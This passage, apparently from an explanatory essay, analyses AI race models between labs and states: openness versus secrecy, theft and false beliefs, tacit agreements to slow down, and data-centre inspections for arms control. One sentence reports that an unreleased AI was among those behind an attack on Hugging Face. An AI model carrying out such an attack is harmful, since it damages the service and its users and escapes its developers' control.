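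The effect of revealing capabilities depends on how close the states are. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little chance of winning and the leader has little to fear. States that discover they are close cut their precautions, most of all in a decisive race, where a slightly higher score almost guarantees victory. When luck matters more, cutting precautions gains a state little, so even close rivals can be careful.

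In the main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. The difference can be small. With the same capabilities and enmity, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% for both public and private knowledge.

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 shows how openness can be dangerous. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite programme only after the Soviet launch. The first American satellite followed four months after Sputnik.

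Whether a laggard will give up is less certain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. In a similar game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe round moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe round by 1.5, so choosing unsafe rounds is an obvious way to catch up. People's behavior in a short game is weak evidence of how governments would behave, but public opinion might also make it hard for a government to admit that it had lost.

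Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness early in a technology's development and more secrecy near the end. They expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology builds on an existing one than when researchers are still looking for an idea that works. AI now seems closer to the first case, since labs can partly predict the gains from more computing power. But Chinese developers have repeatedly caught up within months, so being first may be worth less than it is in these race models.

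The effect of a lead also depends on how much time a lab could save by being careless. Suppose dropping all precautions would save ten months. In the 2013 model with public capabilities and an enmity of 1, a lab with a seven-month lead would choose a safety level of 0.7, while a lab with a one-month lead would choose 0.1. Nobody knows how much time real labs could save by dropping precautions.

### Theft, false beliefs and sabotage

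In both models, learning a rival's capability doesn't change anyone's own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest espionage as a topic for later work, noting that Soviet spies did more than measure American progress.

The 2013 model can show roughly what theft would do. Suppose Larch's capability is 0.9 and its rival's is 0.3, and both know it. Larch can set its safety level at 0.6 without losing, so the risk is 40%. If the rival steals enough know-how to reach 0.6 and Larch finds out, Larch has to cut its safety level to 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%. If Larch doesn't find out, it keeps its safety level at 0.6, and the rival builds the AI first, with a safety level just under 0.3. The risk is again about 70%. A theft that halved the gap in every race would raise the average risk from 67% to 83%.

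False beliefs can raise the risk as much. If Larch wrongly thinks its rival has reached 0.8, it cuts its safety level to 0.1 and the risk is 90%. If Larch learned the truth, the risk would fall back to 40%.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a mistake of this kind. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, while they had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of private information, but in their model a state that doesn't know its rival's capabilities still has correct expectations on average. The Air Force's expectations were badly wrong, so the case for openness is stronger here than in the model.

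Some newer models allow progress to spread between rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a follower that gains from the leader's advances as well as its own research. It distinguishes how many months the follower is behind from how many months the leader could stop and still stay ahead. These can differ because a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy. The follower's safety research advances at only half the leader's full speed, and the follower's AI can also cause a catastrophe, whereas in the 2013 model only the winner's AI can.

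Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers complete openness about methods. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace they would choose together. In an illustrative calculation, three racing labs get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. Spying is unlikely to have the same effect, because a spying lab gets only some of its rival's secrets and keeps its own. Both sides still have a reason to race, and the theft has narrowed the gap between them.

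None of these models lets the loser attack. That weakens the argument that a state which knows it is far behind will give up, because it could try sabotage instead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the resulting dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence. Rivals may keep pace through espionage, but if their spying fails, the project may provoke them into using force.

### Labs that could slow down together

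Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once. A real lab can watch its rival and respond, which makes openness more useful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading AI is ahead of safety research.

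Suppose a firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, and disasters occur at rate λ whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Depending on λ, the firms may be able to agree tacitly to keep pace with safety research.

| Danger | Can the firms keep to a safe pace? |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | No, however quickly each sees the other's progress |
| λ between the two thresholds | Only if each sees the other's new models soon enough |
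| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Yes, even if each sees them late |

If *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between those thresholds, a firm can cheat by developing models that it keeps secret until it deploys them. The longer it can hide them, the bigger the lead it builds before its rival responds, so if the delay is too long, neither firm can trust the other to hold back. A short delay makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing is still an equilibrium too.

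In this version of the race model, a hidden AI can't cause a disaster until its owner deploys it, so the model probably understates the danger of secrecy. One of the AIs behind the attack on Hugging Face, for example, was unreleased.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can't start again, and that its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster is certain. Faster news generally helps, except when each firm only partly trusts the other to act rationally. In that case, faster news can give each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first, although very fast news makes stopping worthwhile again.

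Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results may also apply to the United States and China. But governments, unlike firms, care about security as well as profit, and they can order companies to stop. A government also doesn't know everything its labs know. Larch might see that its rival had slowed down while its own government still believed the rival was racing.

### What inspectors would learn in a data centre

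Two countries that agreed to slow down would each want proof that the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the monitoring needed for such proof is the main obstacle to arms control agreements. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement (the security requirement). Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

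Their model shows how good the monitoring has to be. Let *p* be the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period, *G* what success would gain, *k* the project's cost and *S* the reward the state loses if caught. Let *τ* be the chance that inspectors detect a project that hasn't yet succeeded. Ignoring the lower value of future rewards, the state complies if

[*p* + *τ*(1 − *p*)]*S* ≥ *pG* − *k*.

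With *p* at 20%, *k* at 1, *S* at 10 and *G* at 30, *τ* has to be at least 37.5%. If *G* rises to 50, *τ* has to be at least 87.5%. A state that believed superintelligence would let it dominate the world would put *G* very high, so its rivals would insist on extremely thorough inspections.

Suppose the United States and China banned fully automated AI research, and Chinese inspectors came to Larch's data centre. The inspectors would need to examine the programs and their records to tell the banned research from ordinary work, and this could expose Larch's training methods, its customers' data and perhaps some military work. They would also see the power supplies, the cooling equipment and the guards' routines, so China would know where to strike if relations broke down.

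An inspection system that revealed only whether Larch was complying would reduce this problem, but the inspectors' visits could still help an attacker. The trade-off may be worse for China. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls its press and keeps more secret, because inspectors can learn more of what its government wants to hide.

Iraq's experience after the 1991 Gulf War shows that a state may resist inspection even when it is complying. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never convinced other countries that the programmes had ended for good, and their doubt contributed to the American invasion in 2003.

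States have had more success limiting things they can count from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their largest warships, because spies could check the numbers. They made no such agreement on armies or air forces, where checking would have required inspectors. The United States and China could probably check a limit on total data-centre power without inspecting each other's labs, but either could get round it with more efficient algorithms.
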